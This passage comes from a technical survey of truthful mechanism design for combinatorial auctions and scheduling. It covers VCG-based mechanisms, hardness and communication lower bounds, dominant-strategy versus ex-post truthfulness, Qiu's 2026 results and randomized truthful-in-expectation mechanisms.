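General valuations call for a different range, because an item may be worth nothing by itself, like one shoe from a pair. Grouping the items into k fixed lots gives a ratio of m/√k. Qiu and Weinberg improved this to m/k by using many groupings at once. If the items are grouped at random into ten lots, the probability that a particular set of ten items ends up in ten different lots is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,756. A long enough list of random groupings therefore includes, for every set of ten items, a grouping that separates them, which lets the mechanism divide those items in any way. Only a few bidders can receive many items in the best allocation, and selling everything to one of them captures a fair share of their combined value. The other bidders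 can be sorted into about m/k groups, each receiving so few items in the best allocation that the mechanism can give any one group all of its items.

The mechanism needs about 2ᵏ bits of communication, so halving the ratio requires squaring the communication. Qiu and Weinberg proved that suitable lists of groupings exist, but they know no polynomial-time method for constructing one with certainty. A designer can instead draw a list at random, which very probably works.

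### From a good ratio to an NP-hard problem

Mechanisms of this kind cannot do much better if they have to run in polynomial time. *VC v. VCG* (2009) introduced a way to prove such limits for auctions, and *Inapproximability of Truthful Mechanisms via Generalizations of the VC Dimension* (Daniely, Schapira and Shahaf, 2014) extended it. The 2014 paper's simplest case concerns single-minded bidders who each value their chosen bundle at 1.

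Suppose a maximal-in-range mechanism guarantees a ratio of 256 for 65,536 items. The items are dealt at random to 1,024 bidders, 64 to each, and each bidder wants exactly the items it is dealt. The best allocation satisfies all 1,024 bidders, so the mechanism must satisfy at least four. For every possible deal, the range must contain an allocation that satisfies at least four bidders, so the range must be large.

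We can estimate how large the range is by picking four bidders at random. There are about 46 billion ways to choose four out of 1,024, and the mechanism satisfies at least one such group, so it satisfies the chosen four with a probability of at least 1 in 46 billion. This probability is an average over all groups of four and all sets of 256 items they could be dealt, so it must be at least as high for some specific group and set. The range therefore contains at least one in 46 billion of the ways to deal those 256 items equally among those four bidders. About one in 4,000 of all the 4²⁵⁶ ways to divide the items is an equal deal, so the range contains more than one in 200 trillion of all the divisions.

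This share is tiny, but it would be far smaller if the range restricted where each item could go. If each item could go to only three of the four bidders, for example, the range would contain at most 3²⁵⁶ divisions, or about one in 10³² of the total. Daniely and colleagues prove a general counting lemma that extends the Sauer-Shelah lemma from combinatorics. It implies that any range containing at least one in 300 trillion of all the divisions can divide some set of 17 items among the four bidders in every possible way. The mechanism's range is larger than that, so such a set exists, and the range is said to "shatter" it.

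If the four bidders want only bundles made from those 17 items and nobody else bids, the mechanism finds the exact optimum, because every division of those items is in its range and it always chooses the best allocation in its range. This is easy with four bidders and 17 items. But if the ratio is m^(1−ε) for some fixed ε above zero, the number of shattered items grows roughly as m^(3ε/4) and the number of bidders as m^(ε/4). A polynomial-time mechanism would then solve set packing, the NP-hard problem of accepting as many non-overlapping bundles as possible.

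The argument proves that the shattered items exist but doesn't show how to find them, so Daniely and colleagues have to assume slightly more than P ≠ NP. They assume that some problems in NP can't be solved in polynomial time even by an algorithm that gets a short hint for each input size.

The result means that no polynomial-time VCG-based mechanism for these bidders does substantially better than selling everything as one lot, which has a ratio of at most m. But the greedy rule with critical payments is also truthful and achieves a ratio of √m for the same bidders, so the limit applies to VCG-based mechanisms and not to truthful mechanisms in general.

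### Limits on every truthful mechanism

One way to extend such a limit to every truthful mechanism is to show that all of them are VCG-based, as Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer did in 2008 for combinatorial public projects. Suppose a city must choose exactly ten of 1,024 possible library sites, and each resident has a submodular valuation for the set chosen. If residents are honest, choosing the site that adds the most value, ten times in a row, gives a ratio of at most 1.58. But Papadimitriou and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time VCG-based mechanism for such projects has a ratio as good as m^(1/2−ε). Dobzinski recounts both results in *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010). According to *Limitations of randomized mechanisms for combinatorial auctions* (2011), the proof that only weighted VCG mechanisms are truthful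 works even with two participants.

The approach depends on everyone sharing the same outcome. In an auction, a bidder doesn't care how the others divide the items it fails to get, so other kinds of truthful rules are possible, and nobody has a useful description of them all. The 2008 proof does not apply even if the only change is to let the city choose fewer than ten sites.

Dobzinski found a proof that does not need such a description. A truthful mechanism has to give each bidder its favourite bundle from a price list that depends only on the other bidders' reports. Dobzinski calls the bundles on that list the bidder's menu. He proves that a good approximation ratio requires long menus and that finding the favourite bundle on a long menu can take too many queries.

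Dobzinski first gives the other bidders random values, so that each item is worth 1 to a bidder with probability 1/n, where n is the number of bidders, and almost nothing otherwise. If the mechanism has a good approximation ratio, then for some of these values the remaining bidder faces a menu with exponentially many bundles of the same size and nearly the same price, while any larger bundle containing one of them costs noticeably more. He then gives this bidder a submodular valuation under which all of these bundles are worth the same except one, which is worth very slightly more. A truthful mechanism must sell the bidder that bundle. Value queries about other bundles don't reveal which one it is, so the mechanism may have to query almost all of them.

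For a deterministic truthful mechanism with a ratio of n/10, the theorem requires at least

e^(m/n²) / (10 × n² × m⁶)

value queries. With m = 1,024, this is less than one query for every possible ratio, so the theorem implies nothing about an auction of that size. With 40,000 items and 20 bidders, a mechanism that guarantees half of the best welfare needs more than a trillion queries. As m grows, any ratio of m^(1/2−ε) requires exponentially many, whereas polynomially many are enough for a ratio of 1.58 if bidders are honest. Dobzinski's theorem also covers mechanisms that choose at random among deterministic truthful ones.

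Dobzinski and Vondrák (2012) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* that, for at least some submodular valuations, the problem remains hard even if bidders submit a short, complete description of their preferences instead of answering value queries about one bundle after another. In their construction, the bidder's description contains a logical formula, and a bundle receives the bonus if it corresponds to a way of making the formula true. Finding such a bundle is as hard as deciding whether a formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem. The description also has to identify the bundles on the menu, which depends on the mechanism, so they build a description of the mechanism into the valuation. They conclude that no polynomial-time deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio of m^(1/2−ε) for these valuations, unless randomised algorithms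 can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with only one-sided errors.

These bidders are unusual because, given a price for each item, choosing a favourite bundle is NP-hard for them. Dobzinski and Vondrák left open whether a similar limit holds when bidders can make this choice efficiently. The hardness might therefore come partly from the bidders' own decisions rather than from the auctioneer's task.

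For general valuations, the loss can be larger still. Daniely and colleagues constructed valuations with short descriptions for which a fast algorithm achieves a ratio of m^ε when bidders are honest, but no polynomial-time deterministic truthful mechanism achieves m^(1−ε). This holds for any fixed ε above zero, under the same assumption about hints as before. Requiring both truthfulness and speed can therefore worsen the ratio by almost a factor of m.

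### When only communication is limited

Despite the limits on value queries and time, bidders with unlimited computing power might still reach a good allocation truthfully by exchanging a modest number of bits, using questions of any kind. To rule this out, researchers have to show that making the mechanism truthful requires more communication.

Dobzinski later developed a tool for this called taxation complexity, which *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) explains. The taxation complexity of a mechanism is the logarithm of the largest number of different menus, prices included, that it can present to one bidder. If the possible valuations are varied enough, a truthful mechanism needs at least as much communication as learning one bidder's full menu, up to a polynomial difference. One can therefore prove a limit by showing that a good ratio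 requires menus that take exponentially many bits to learn.

For two bidders, Dobzinski's work also implies that a limit on simultaneous protocols, in which each bidder sends one message without seeing the other's, applies to truthful mechanisms with any number of rounds. Assadi and colleagues used this in 2020 to show the first communication gap between truthful mechanisms and algorithms for honest bidders. With polynomial communication, two honest XOS bidders can achieve a ratio of 4/3, or about 1.333, but a truthful mechanism cannot do better than about 1.341. The difference is less than 1%, and it disappears with a third bidder, because then even honest bidders cannot do better than about 1.42.

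Ron and colleagues found a larger gap for three bidders who are each subadditive or single-minded. An approximation ratio of 2 is achievable when the bidders are honest, but no deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can do better than 1 + √3, or about 2.73.

The reason is that the mechanism must price a bundle without information about how much other bidders need it. Suppose two subadditive bidders could get a total value of 1 from all the items, and a single-minded bidder wants a certain bundle, which the mechanism prices at p. If the single-minded bidder's value is just above p, it buys the bundle. The other two may then get almost nothing, so welfare is about p instead of 1. If its value is just below p, it doesn't buy. The other two might have done equally well without the bundle, so the best possible welfare was 1 + p. But two subadditive bidders cannot reliably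 find an allocation worth more than half of their optimum without exponential communication, so the mechanism gets only about 1/2. The ratio of optimal to achieved welfare is 1/p in the first case and 2(1 + p) in the second. The worse ratio is smallest at p ≈ 0.366, where both are 2.73. The full proof also has to ensure that some communication among the bidders does not reveal how much the other two need the bundle.

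This gap persists as the number of bidders grows, but only up to roughly the logarithm of the number of items. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, showed that it does not extend to auctions with polynomially many bidders. Adding many single-minded bidders to many subadditive ones worsens the best ratio for honest participants from 2 to 3, even though each single-minded bidder can describe its preferences in a short message. A proof that truthful mechanisms cannot beat 2.73 then shows no loss from truthfulness, because honest participants cannot beat 3 either.

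Constant factors such as these are far from the ratios in the table. For general valuations, honest bidders can achieve a ratio of √m with polynomial communication, while the best known truthful mechanism achieves only m/log m. Qiu reported in October 2026 that no one has proved a non-trivial lower bound on communication that applies to all deterministic ex-post truthful mechanisms with general valuations. Such a mechanism might therefore still match the √m of honest bidders.

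Many researchers suspect that no deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can beat VCG-based ones. In more than two decades, nobody has found one that beats the best VCG-based mechanism of its time for submodular, XOS, subadditive or general valuations. Qiu and Weinberg proved that VCG-based mechanisms cannot improve on m/log m for general valuations. For submodular valuations, their limit of √m/log m, or about 3 for 1,024 items, is fairly close to what their mechanism achieves. But this failed search is weak evidence about mechanisms that nobody can yet describe. For auctions of identical items, Dobzinski and Nisan found truthful mechanisms that are not VCG-based and beat those that are, though these new mechanisms need exponential communication.

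Qiu points out that, for general valuations, a ratio of m/log m is already the best possible if the mechanism has to be VCG-based, run in polynomial time, use only value queries, or make honesty a dominant strategy. A deterministic mechanism that beats this ratio with polynomial communication would have to lack all four properties.

### Scheduling, where truthfulness alone is costly

In the auctions, VCG maximises exactly what the auctioneer cares about. Nisan and Ronen posed a problem with a different goal in 1999. A manager wants to distribute jobs among n machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible. Each machine's owner privately knows how long each job would take on it, and bears a cost equal to the time the machine works.

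VCG minimises the total hours worked, so it gives each job to the machine that can do it fastest and pays that machine's owner an amount equal to the second-shortest time. Suppose there are ten machines and ten jobs, and each job takes 60 minutes on the first machine and 61 on any other. VCG gives all ten jobs to the first machine, which takes ten hours, although giving one job to each machine would finish them all in 61 minutes. With n machines, VCG never takes more than n times as long as the best schedule, because its total hours are no more than that schedule's, in which no machine works beyond the finishing time.

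Nisan and Ronen showed that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 2, however much computing power it uses. Suppose there are two machines and 100 jobs that each take an hour on either machine. One of the machines, say the second, receives at least 50 jobs. The first machine then becomes almost instantaneous at the jobs it received and very slightly slower at all the others. A truthful mechanism must give it the same jobs as before, because any other set would violate the test for circles of two. The second machine therefore still has at least 50 hours of work, but the two machines could share that work and finish in about half the time. With more jobs, the ratio approaches 2.

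Nisan and Ronen conjectured that the true limit is n, the number of machines, so no deterministic truthful mechanism can improve on VCG's guarantee. For two decades, the best proven limits were no higher than 3. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved the conjecture in 2023. In their proof, only two machines can do each job in a reasonable time, so the machines form the points of a graph and the jobs form the lines between them.

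The idea is easiest to see for a mechanism that gives each machine a fixed weight and assigns each job to the machine with the lowest product of weight and time. Suppose the machine with the lowest weight shares one job with each of the other n − 1 machines, and each shared job takes an hour on either machine, or a moment less on the lowest-weight one. Suppose also that there is a one-hour job only the lowest-weight machine can do. The mechanism assigns all n jobs to that machine, which needs n hours. The best schedule gives each shared job to the other machine that can do it and finishes everything in one hour.

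Other truthful mechanisms are harder to analyze because how they treat one job can depend on the reported times for another, so they may have no fixed weights. Christodoulou and colleagues place a very large number of jobs between each pair of machines and show that, if a truthful mechanism had a ratio below n, some machine and some selection of its shared jobs would behave much as in the simple case. That would force a ratio of n, a contradiction.

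Requiring tractability adds nothing to the loss here, because VCG only has to find the fastest machine for each job. If the owners were honest, a polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee an approximation ratio of 2. The loss also depends on each owner having separate private information about every job. If an owner's only private information is the machine's overall speed, a monotone rule is enough for truthfulness, and Kovács found a fast monotone algorithm with a ratio of 3.

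## Is a dominant strategy harder to provide than an honest equilibrium?

A dominant strategy has to be best even when other participants behave spitefully or at random, which ex-post truthfulness doesn't require. Providing this stronger guarantee can take exponentially more communication in a protocol with several rounds.

### Bidding aloud

Alice and Bob are bidding for a painting under the second-price rule, but Alice must bid aloud before Bob does. The painting is worth 5 euros to her. If Bob bids his own value, whatever it is, her best bid is 5, just as in a sealed-bid auction. Bob also does best to bid his value. Honesty is therefore an ex-post equilibrium.

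Now suppose Bob plans to bid 100 if Alice says 5 and 0 if she says anything else. She loses the painting if she bids honestly, but if she says 4, she wins it for nothing and gains 5. Since lying is better against this plan, honesty is not a dominant strategy.

The plan doesn't serve Bob's interests. If the painting is worth 3 to him and Alice says 5, he buys it for 5 and loses 2. No honest bidder would follow it, because a bidder who values the painting at 100 would bid 100 whatever Alice said, and one who values it at 0 would always bid 0. In *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020) call such a strategy "crazy" and name two conditions that make it possible. Bob must learn something about Alice's type, and then be able to choose between a response that is good for her and one that is bad. Qiu uses the more neutral term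 "contingent strategy".

A designer who is sure that Bob will pursue his own interests can ignore any plan of his that doesn't serve them. But Bob might want to hurt Alice, or he might be confused. The designer of a protocol for AI systems, such as a debate with several rounds, may not know what the participants want and so has more reason to seek a dominant strategy.

### The price of sealed reports

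If Alice and Bob submit sealed bids at the same time, Bob can't react to Alice's bid, and any bid he makes is one that some honest type would make. So if honesty is best for Alice against every honest type of Bob, it is best against anything he can do. The same is true of any protocol in which each participant sends a single message without seeing the others', as long as the operator rejects messages that no honest type would send.

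Every protocol with several rounds has a sealed version, in which each participant submits a complete plan of what they would say at every point and the operator plays out the plans. But a protocol that uses c bits can have up to about 2ᶜ histories, and each plan has to cover them all. Rubinstein and colleagues note that the gap in communication between dominant-strategy and equilibrium truthfulness is therefore at most exponential.

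A sealed-bid sale of one painting requires no extra communication, because each bidder has only one number to report. A general valuation over m items has 2ᵐ numbers, one for each bundle. In a protocol with several rounds, bidders don't have to report them all, only those for bundles that earlier answers have made relevant. But bidders then learn about one another between rounds, so they can use strategies that depend on what they have learned.

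Some interactive protocols still provide a dominant strategy. In an ascending auction, the price of the painting rises until one bidder drops out. Alice does best to stay in until the price reaches 5. If she leaves sooner, she gets nothing, so Bob cannot reward her for leaving, and if she stays longer, she can only win at a loss.

### The first exponential gap

Rubinstein and colleagues were the first to show that providing a dominant strategy can require exponentially more communication than providing an ex-post equilibrium. Their example is artificial, but it needs only two participants.

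Suppose Alice and Bob have to divide 20 items into two halves of ten. Alice cares about only one split. She values one of its halves at 4, the other at 1, and any other set of ten at 0. There are 92,378 possible splits, and in each one Bob values one half at 5 and the other at 0. Social welfare is highest if they use Alice's split and Bob gets the half he prefers. They can find this outcome with 18 bits of communication, because Alice can name her split in 17 bits and Bob can reply with one. If they had to report simultaneously, Bob would have to state his preference for all 92,378 splits.

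Honesty is a dominant strategy in the less demanding protocol if Alice doesn't have to say which half she prefers. She gets 4 or 1 for naming her true split and nothing for naming any other.

This no longer works if they divide two separate sets of 20 items and Alice's total value is the sum of her values for her two shares. Suppose Bob plans to leave her the worse half of both sets, worth 2 in total, if she names her true splits. If she names her true split for the first set and a false one for the second, he plans to leave her the better half of the first set, which alone is worth 4. Alice then gains by lying about the second set. Bob doesn't need to know which half she prefers, because a dominant strategy has to be best against every plan, including one that hurts her by accident.

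Rubinstein and colleagues prove that no other protocol avoids the problem with little communication. With 20 items in each set, the interactive protocol uses 36 bits, but a dominant-strategy protocol without payments needs thousands. With 40 items, the interactive protocol uses 76 bits and the dominant-strategy protocol needs billions. The gap remains exponential if the protocol can use payments. It also remains if the operator can keep messages secret, because Bob can't give a short answer unless he learns which splits the question is about.

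Even an ex-post equilibrium can require much more communication than finding the outcome. In another example by Rubinstein and colleagues, two honest participants, Alice and Bob, need only about log n bits to find the outcome, but the payment that keeps Alice honest has to encode all n bits of Bob's type.

### Auctions that seemed easy

*On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) shows that the gap also appears in standard auctions. In one case, an auctioneer sells m identical items to two bidders, who value each additional item no more than the one before. The best division lies where one bidder's value for an additional item falls below the other's. A binary search finds this point in about 20 steps for a million items, and VCG payments make honesty an ex-post equilibrium. But if honesty has to be a dominant strategy and the division has to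 be exactly optimal, the bidders must send on the order of m log m bits, about as many as it takes to describe a whole valuation.

To see why, suppose Bob will receive the same number of items whether his first message is X or Y. Under VCG, he pays what Alice loses by not having those items. If her first message leaves open whether that loss is 3 or 8, she can plan to behave as if it were 8 after X and 3 after Y. Bob would then save 5 by sending Y, even if X is his honest message. Alice's first message can prevent this only by settling how much she would lose. This holds for almost every possible division, so her first message has to reveal practically her entire valuation. The full proof reaches the same conclusion without assuming VCG payments.

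In this auction, only the exact optimum requires many queries. Dobzinski and colleagues also give a dominant-strategy mechanism that uses a modest number of queries to come within 1% of the best welfare, or as close as the designer likes.

The results are worse for combinatorial auctions, where the items are not identical. For gross-substitutes valuations, VCG finds the optimum with polynomial communication in an ex-post equilibrium, but Dobzinski and colleagues prove that a dominant-strategy mechanism needs exponential communication to do the same. They left open whether a dominant-strategy mechanism could come close to the optimum with polynomial communication. For general valuations, they prove that no deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism with polynomial communication achieves an approximation ratio of m^(1−ε) for m items, for any fixed ε above zero. Such a mechanism can therefore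 do little better than sell all the items as one lot.

The gap depends on the number of bidders and the variety of their valuations. Dobzinski showed in 2016 that if there are two bidders and their possible valuations include the whole XOS class, any ex-post truthful mechanism has a dominant-strategy version that needs only polynomially more communication. According to Rubinstein and colleagues, the proof for general valuations works because such mechanisms have low taxation complexity, which means it takes few bits to identify the menu a bidder faces. The two-bidder examples in which dominant strategies need much more communication involve narrower classes of valuations, so they don't contradict this result. Dobzinski and colleagues show that the result fails for three bidders, even if they can have any valuations.

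### Qiu's lower bounds

In a preprint dated 6 October 2026, Qiu answers the question about gross substitutes. If a deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism uses at most 2^γ bits, where γ is between log m and m, its approximation ratio is at least of the following order:

- m/γ for general valuations
- (m/γ)^(1/5) for XOS valuations
- (m/γ)^(1/7) for gross-substitutes valuations.

Polynomial communication means that γ is a constant multiple of log m. For gross substitutes, an ex-post truthful mechanism then achieves a ratio of 1, while the ratio of any dominant-strategy mechanism grows without limit as the number of items increases. The ratio of any dominant-strategy mechanism also grows without limit for submodular valuations, because they include gross substitutes.

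The proof extends a method that Dobzinski and colleagues developed. It starts from an allocation problem that is hard when all participants must send their messages at the same time, and shows that a good dominant-strategy mechanism could be used to solve it.

In the hard problem, the bidders form groups. Each group has a private set of items that only one of its members values highly, and all the groups share a common pool of items that adds little to the total. Each bidder has a list of about 2^γ sets, each with a high or low value. The group's private set is on this list, but the members can't tell which one it is.

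The problem would be easy with two rounds of messages. In the first, the groups could list the items that interest them, and the overlap would reveal the common pool. In the second, one member of each group could claim the private set. But if each bidder can send only one short message, that message cannot cover the whole list. A referee who must divide the items using these messages can do little better than guess which member of each group should get the private set. The larger the groups, the smaller the share of the optimum the referee can expect to achieve.

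In a dominant-strategy mechanism for these bidders, Alice is a bidder whose message depends on her valuation in the first round where anyone's does. Qiu adds one extra item, for which the bidders' values can vary widely. If Bob's message in this round didn't depend on how much he wanted the extra item, he could then treat Alice much as he did when she bid aloud, competing hard for the item after one of her messages and letting her have it at a low price after another. Some type of Alice would gain by lying. Bob's message in this round must therefore depend on how much he wants the extra item, and so must every other bidder's. For general valuations, the full set of items takes the place of the extra item.

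The others can use the same trick against Bob. At some point, a tiny increase in his value for the extra item changes his honest message from X to Y. The types just below and just above that point are almost identical, so either could imitate the other and earn nearly as much as it does. If the other bidders could leave Bob with very little after X but behave normally after Y, the type that honestly sends X would do better to send Y. This can't happen in a dominant-strategy mechanism, so the first round of messages must guarantee a bidder who sends X nearly as much as Y would bring under normal play, whatever the others do in later rounds.

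This guarantee is useful only if it is large, but a bidder who gets the private set might have to pay almost its full value. Qiu therefore considers a type of Bob who values the private set twice as much. Bob's message is so short compared with his list that it usually can't rule out this type. Suppose the ordinary type gets the private set, which is worth 100 to him. He pays at most 100, because the mechanism never makes an honest bidder worse off. The doubled type could gain at least about 100 by imitating him, so he must gain at least as much by being honest. By the previous step, a bidder of practically the same type who sends Bob's actual message is guaranteed a value of nearly 100.

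The bidders send only the messages they would send in the first round, with a few values on their lists doubled at random. The referee uses these guarantees to choose a type for each bidder. Among the types consistent with the bidder's message, it picks the one that can guarantee itself the most. It then simulates the rest of the mechanism with those types and gives each private set to a random member of its group, with probability proportional to the value that member obtains in the simulation. The calculation could take an astronomical amount of time, but the theorem concerns only communication. If the mechanism had a good approximation ratio, this procedure would have one too, even though each bidder sends only one short message. That is impossible with such short messages, so no such mechanism exists.

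Dobzinski and colleagues used bidders who value each bundle at either 0 or 1, so any guaranteed gain meant the bidder would get a whole set it wanted. An XOS or gross-substitutes bidder, however, can gain a little from a few items without getting the whole set. Qiu uses the doubled type to get around this difficulty.

### How far the lower bounds reach

For general valuations, Qiu and Weinberg's mechanism matches the bound up to a constant factor. For gross substitutes, the best achievable ratio could be anywhere between (m/log m)^(1/7) and roughly √m, which an older dominant-strategy mechanism achieves. Qiu points out that the method can't close this gap entirely. Simultaneous messages are enough to achieve a ratio of about m^(1/3) for honest bidders with subadditive valuations, so a proof based on the difficulty of simultaneous communication can't establish a lower bound above that.

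The theorems show how the loss grows, but they show little about auctions of realistic size. With the constants in Qiu's proof, the bound for gross substitutes only rules anything out when there are more than 10²⁰ items. The proof also allows bidders' values to differ by far larger factors than in any real auction.

The bounds also apply only to mechanisms that are deterministic and individually rational (an honest bidder never ends up with a loss) and that never pay the bidders. They assume that bidders see all of one another's messages. Dobzinski and colleagues make the same assumption, but note that private channels to a trusted operator help in one known case, an auction with several copies of each item. They leave open how much private channels could help in general.

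Other researchers have had almost no time to check the preprint. Qiu says that GPT 5.6 Pro, a language model, helped prove the results. The model largely generated a lower bound for two bidders, which Qiu then helped generalise to many bidders. Qiu takes full responsibility for the content.

### A better mechanism for two bidders

For two submodular bidders, Qiu also gives a randomised mechanism with polynomial communication that achieves an approximation ratio of (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. Honesty is a dominant strategy even for a bidder who knows the random draws in advance. Selling everything as one lot gives a ratio of 2, and nobody previously knew whether a mechanism with polynomial communication could do better for two submodular bidders, even if it was randomised and only ex-post truthful.

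The mechanism combines two simple methods that fail in different situations. The first gives each item to a random bidder, which ignores the bidders' reports and achieves at least half of the best welfare on average. The second holds a second-price sale for every item in parallel. Each bidder reports how much each item would add to what it already has. The higher bidder for an item gains the right to buy it at the lower bid, and each bidder then chooses which of the items available to it to buy.

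Honesty is a dominant strategy in the parallel sales because a bidder's report affects only which items it may buy, while its rival sets the prices. If the rival's figure for an item is higher than the bidder's honest one, the bidder would gain nothing from the right to buy it, since an item never adds more to a larger bundle than it adds by itself. An honest report therefore gives the bidder the right to buy every item it could want. The rival also can't respond to the report later in a way that affects the bidder, because neither bidder's purchases change the other's options.

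The parallel sales work well if the items' values add up, because each item then goes to the bidder who values it more. They can fail badly if items are substitutes. Suppose there are ten items, bidder 1 wants only one and values it at 10, and bidder 2 values every item at 9. Bidder 1 wins the right to buy all ten but buys only one, and the other nine go unsold. Welfare is 10, compared with 91 under the best allocation and about 55 under random allocation. However, when each item has value for only one of the bidders, random allocation wastes half of the welfare and the parallel sales waste none.

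Qiu's mechanism allocates some of the items at random and sells the rest in parallel, which guarantees about 62% of the best possible welfare. It needs submodular bidders because the items a bidder receives at random change what the remaining items are worth to them. A submodular bidder's valuation of the remaining items is still submodular, but a bidder who is only subadditive might now value two of them more together than separately, and honest reports in the parallel sales might no longer be best for that bidder.

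Qiu proves that a randomised mechanism of this kind needs exponential communication to guarantee 99.99% of the optimal welfare for two bidders, even when their valuations come from a small subclass of gross substitutes. It is still unknown whether a deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism with polynomial communication can achieve an approximation ratio better than 2 for the same subclass.

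## Which weaker guarantees of honesty make the problem tractable again?

Most of the limits so far apply to deterministic mechanisms in which an agent never gains by lying, whatever the others' types. A designer who accepts a weaker guarantee can often get a fast mechanism with much better welfare. The mechanism may use a lottery and make honesty best on average, rely on known probabilities for each type, or leave small gains from lying.

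### A lottery in place of fractions

Three bidders compete for items a, b and c. Bidder 1 wants a and b, bidder 2 wants b and c, and bidder 3 wants a and c. Each values its pair at 1. For simplicity, we assume the auctioneer knows which pair each bidder wants but not how much the bidder values it. Any two pairs share an item, so only one bidder can win and the highest possible total value is 1.

If the auctioneer could sell fractions, selling each bidder half a pair would use up every item and give a total of 1.5. Finding the best fractional allocation is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. VCG is therefore tractable in the fractional auction, although bidders cannot use half a pair.

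Lavi and Swamy, in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design via Linear Programming*, turn the fractions into probabilities. Only one of the three bidders can win, so the auctioneer can't give each a one-half chance. Dividing by 1.5 reduces each chance to one third, which the auctioneer can implement by drawing one of the three at random.

The auctioneer also divides the VCG payments by 1.5. Without bidder 1, the other two could get a total value of 1 in the fractional auction, because both want c. With bidder 1, they get half each, which also adds up to 1. Bidder 1 causes them no loss and pays nothing, so its average gain is 1/3.

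Overbidding makes no difference unless bidder 1 bids more than 2. The best fractional allocation then gives it the whole pair, so after the division by 1.5 it wins with probability 2/3, and the rest of the time nobody wins. The others now lose 1 in the fractional auction, so bidder 1 pays 2/3 on average, which the auctioneer collects by charging 1 whenever bidder 1 wins. Because the pair is worth only 1 to bidder 1, its average gain falls from 1/3 to zero.

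The same reasoning works in general. VCG makes honesty the best strategy in the fractional auction. Dividing every probability and payment by the same number divides every average gain by that number, so honesty still maximises the average payoff over the random draws. This property is called truthfulness in expectation.

The auctioneer has to use the same divisor for all reports, even though all three items then sometimes go unsold. Suppose bidder 1's value is 1.90 and the auctioneer divides by 1.5 only when the best fractional allocation splits the pairs. An honest bid then gains 0.63 on average, but a bid above 2 wins for certain at a price of 1 and gains 0.90. With a fixed divisor, the same lie gains only 0.60.

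### How the method works for larger auctions

The divisor, α, must be at least the integrality gap, which is the largest possible ratio of the best fractional total to the best total with whole bundles. Lavi and Swamy's method also requires a fast algorithm that, for any bids, finds an allocation worth at least the best fractional total divided by α.

That algorithm guarantees that a suitable lottery exists. If none did, there would be weights, one for each bidder and bundle, under which the scaled-down fractional allocation is worth more than every whole allocation. But running the algorithm with those weights as bids would produce a whole allocation worth at least as much, a contradiction. (Some weights may be negative, but the auctioneer can leave those bundles out.) The auctioneer can construct the lottery in a similar way, using a method for solving linear programs that generates weights,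 for which the algorithm returns allocations. A polynomial number of these allocations make up the lottery.

For general valuations, this gives an approximation ratio on the order of √m for m items, or 32 for 1,024 items if constants are ignored. Fast algorithms achieve the same ratio with honest bidders, while the best known deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio of about 102 for 1,024 items. If the seller has B copies of each item and each bidder wants at most one copy of each, the ratio improves to m^(1/(B+1)), which is 4 for 1,024 items with four copies each.

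The bidders' valuations need short descriptions, such as a list of polynomially many bundles with their values. Otherwise the auctioneer has to use demand queries, setting a price for each item and asking the bidder for their favourite bundle at those prices. With several rounds of queries, honesty is a bidder's best strategy on average only if the other bidders are honest too.

The method is less useful for narrower classes of valuations. The integrality gap is a worst case over all valuations, so the divisor stays the same even if every bidder is submodular. *Truthfulness via Proxies* (Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg, 2010) constructs the lottery more directly and achieves a ratio of log m/log log m for submodular bidders.

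Lavi and Swamy's method runs in polynomial time but is also slow in practice. Kraft, Fadaei and Bichler (2014), in *Fast Convex Decomposition for Truthful Social Welfare Approximation*, attribute this to the ellipsoid method, which proposes the weights. They replace it with a simpler procedure that runs the approximation algorithm a quadratic number of times and worsens the ratio only from α to α(1 + ε), for any ε > 0.

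All of these guarantees assume that participants care only about their average gain and cannot predict the draw. In the earlier example, bidder 1 has a value of 1.90. An honest bid gives it a one-third chance of gaining 1.90, while a bid above 2 gives it a two-thirds chance of gaining 0.90. The honest bid is slightly better on average, but a bidder who dislikes risk may prefer the higher bid. A bidder who knew it would lose the draw after bidding honestly but win after overbidding would certainly lie. Reinforcement learning usually trains AI systems to maximise average reward, so the assumption about averages may fit them better than it fits people.

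### Optimising the lottery directly

Randomly rounding the best fractional allocation is rarely truthful, because a different report may lead to a lottery that is better for everyone. Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan (2011), in *From Convex Optimization to Randomized Mechanisms*, instead choose the fractional allocation with the highest expected welfare after rounding. The auctioneer then optimises exactly over a fixed set of lotteries, as a maximal-in-range mechanism does over a fixed set of allocations. With VCG payments, honest reporting therefore maximises each bidder's expected utility.

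This optimisation is often too hard. If rounding leaves every whole allocation unchanged, the best lottery is at least as good as the best allocation, so finding it means solving the original NP-hard problem. To avoid this, the rounding has to make some good allocations worse.

Dughmi and colleagues use a rule that gives an item to a bidder with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the fraction of the item assigned to that bidder. A bidder assigned the whole item receives it only 63% of the time, and otherwise nobody does. A submodular bidder keeps at least 63% of its value on average, so the approximation ratio is about 1.58.

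In return, the optimisation becomes easy for some valuations. Suppose the items are billboards and an advertiser values a set of them by the number of people who see at least one. Let s be the sum of the fractions assigned to the advertiser over all the billboards that a particular person passes. That person sees at least one of the advertiser's billboards with probability 1 − e^(−s). This function is concave. Its graph rises ever more slowly and has no separate peaks where a search could get stuck. The sum of these functions over all people and advertisers is also concave, so computers can maximise it efficiently.

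The argument extends to matroid rank sums, a large subclass of submodular valuations that includes the billboard example. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on a ratio of 1.58 for these bidders, even if they are honest. *A Truthful Randomized Mechanism for Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Optimization* (2011) achieves the same ratio for public projects, such as choosing library sites.

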